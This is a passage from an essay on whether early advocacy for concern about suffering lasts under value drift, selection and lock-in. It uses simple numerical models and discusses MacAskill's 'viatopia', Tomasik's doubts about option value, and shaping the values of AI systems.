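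Suppose 90% of agents in the first civilisation and 10% in the second care about suffering at the start. The table shows the share who care in later periods. Concern spreads when a = 0.02 and b = 0.0002, and it fades when the two values are swapped.

| Periods | First civilisation, concern spreads | Second civilisation, concern spreads | First civilisation, concern fades | Second civilisation, concern fades |
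|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 50 | 96% | 67% | 33% | 4% |
| 100 | 98% | 87% | 13% | 2% |
| 200 | 99% | 98% | 2% | 1% |

If concern spreads, the share who care about suffering reaches 99% in the long run, which makes early influence redundant. The share falls to 1% if concern fades, and early influence is lost over time. In both cases, less than 2% of the original difference between the civilisations remains after 200 periods, so someone who measured only how much the early teaching still mattered couldn't tell the two cases apart.

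Added up over all periods before it fades, the early difference is equivalent to about 40 periods in which everyone cares instead of nobody. That could prevent a lot of suffering, though only a small part of the total if most suffering beings will live much later. The difference could also become permanent if it had not yet faded when lock-in happened, meaning an event that fixes values for good. With a 1% chance of lock-in each period, about a third of the early difference would survive on average.

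Drift alone doesn't remove an advocate's expected influence, as another example shows. Suppose a civilisation's concern for suffering can range from 0 (none) to 10 (as much as possible). Each period it moves one step up or down with equal probability, until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. Since steps up and down are equally likely, the average final position equals the starting position. A civilisation that starts at 5 therefore has a 50% chance of ending at 10, and one that starts at 6 has a 60% chance. An advocate who moves a civilisation from 5 to 6 can't know whether this will change the result, but has raised the chance of ending at 10 by ten percentage points. If the range had no permanent ends, as in a random walk through moral views, the same head start would shrink relative to the distance wandered.

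Selection can make a large difference. Suppose a civilisation's concern for suffering moves in steps between 0 and 100 and becomes permanent at either end. If each step is equally likely to go up or down, civilisations that start at 50 and 60 again have a 50% and 60% chance of reaching 100. But if competition gave each step a 55% chance of going down, both chances would be below 0.1%. So unless lock-in comes soon, a slight but steady pressure against concern for suffering is more dangerous than a lot of random drift.

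### Teaching agents how to reflect

Advocates could respond by trying to influence how agents reflect instead of what they conclude. In the model with probabilities a and b, the long-run share of agents who care depends on those probabilities, not on how many agents care at the start. If b is 0.02, raising a from 0.0002 to 0.002 raises that share from 1% to 9%. An institution that made every generation look honestly at the lives of farm animals and feeling machines might have a similar effect. But institutions drift too, and if people stopped looking, a would fall back and the gain would gradually disappear.

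In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) wants to protect society's ability to find good values, whatever they turn out to be. He uses the word "viatopia" for a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. It would plausibly have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. He thinks committing now to one vision of the future would be a great mistake, because people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like.

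This is persuasive about the best futures, but people can rule out the worst ones without knowing which is best. How much they should want to rule them out in advance depends on how they weigh suffering. MacAskill estimates that bads like suffering deserve roughly four to ten times as much weight as goods like happiness, and he suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks. Someone who gives absolute priority to preventing the worst suffering has more reason to fear that an open process will go wrong.

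### Leaving the question open

Advocates may be wrong, and successful teaching would make their mistakes last. According to the option-value argument, people should therefore keep civilisation going and leave its major choices to later generations, who will know more. Those generations can stop spreading into space if they discover that it is bad, or go ahead if they discover that it is good, perhaps with ways of reducing suffering that nobody has thought of yet.

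Tomasik objects that this assumes later generations will do the right thing, when they would probably often do the wrong thing. The value of leaving the choice to them depends on their finding the right answer, wanting to act on it and still being able to. If each of these had an 80% chance given the ones before, waiting would lead to the right action only about half the time. An advocate who was 70% confident in her present view might do better by instilling it, unless entrenching a wrong view would be much worse than failing to entrench a right one. Tomasik is still open to waiting, because he thinks it might benefit others enough for them to compensate people who want to reduce suffering, and that everyone could gain with the right concessions.

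Advocates can instill some views and leave others open. Parents can teach a child that cruelty is wrong without deciding for her which animals feel pain. Similarly, developers could train an AI system to care about whatever can suffer and let it find out what that includes. It could then correct its teachers' mistakes about consciousness without having to rediscover that suffering matters. It is harder to decide what to teach about how much happiness could make up for agony, because reflection may not settle that.

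### Acting as if early values last

Early influence has no lasting effect if future agents would come to care about suffering without it, or would stop caring despite it. Advocates might therefore conclude that they should act as if values are path dependent. This reasoning is good for someone choosing between two ways of instilling concern, because they can ignore the cases in which neither has a lasting effect.

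Assuming that values are path dependent is bad reasoning for someone choosing between early influence and something else. Suppose a project to shape the values of AI systems would prevent 100 units of suffering if values are path dependent and none otherwise, while improving conditions on farms would prevent 30 units in either case. The AI project is better only if path dependence is more than 30% likely. Someone who assumed path dependence would choose the AI project even if path dependence was only 5% likely.

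Assadi raises a similar difficulty for people who want to stop competition from deciding the future. They have most reason to worry if individual decisions have little effect on history, but in that case their own efforts will probably have little effect too. Some remedies are also dangerous. A world government could restrain competition, but it could become a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. Advocates who persuaded such a government to protect animals but forgot about machines might make that omission permanent.
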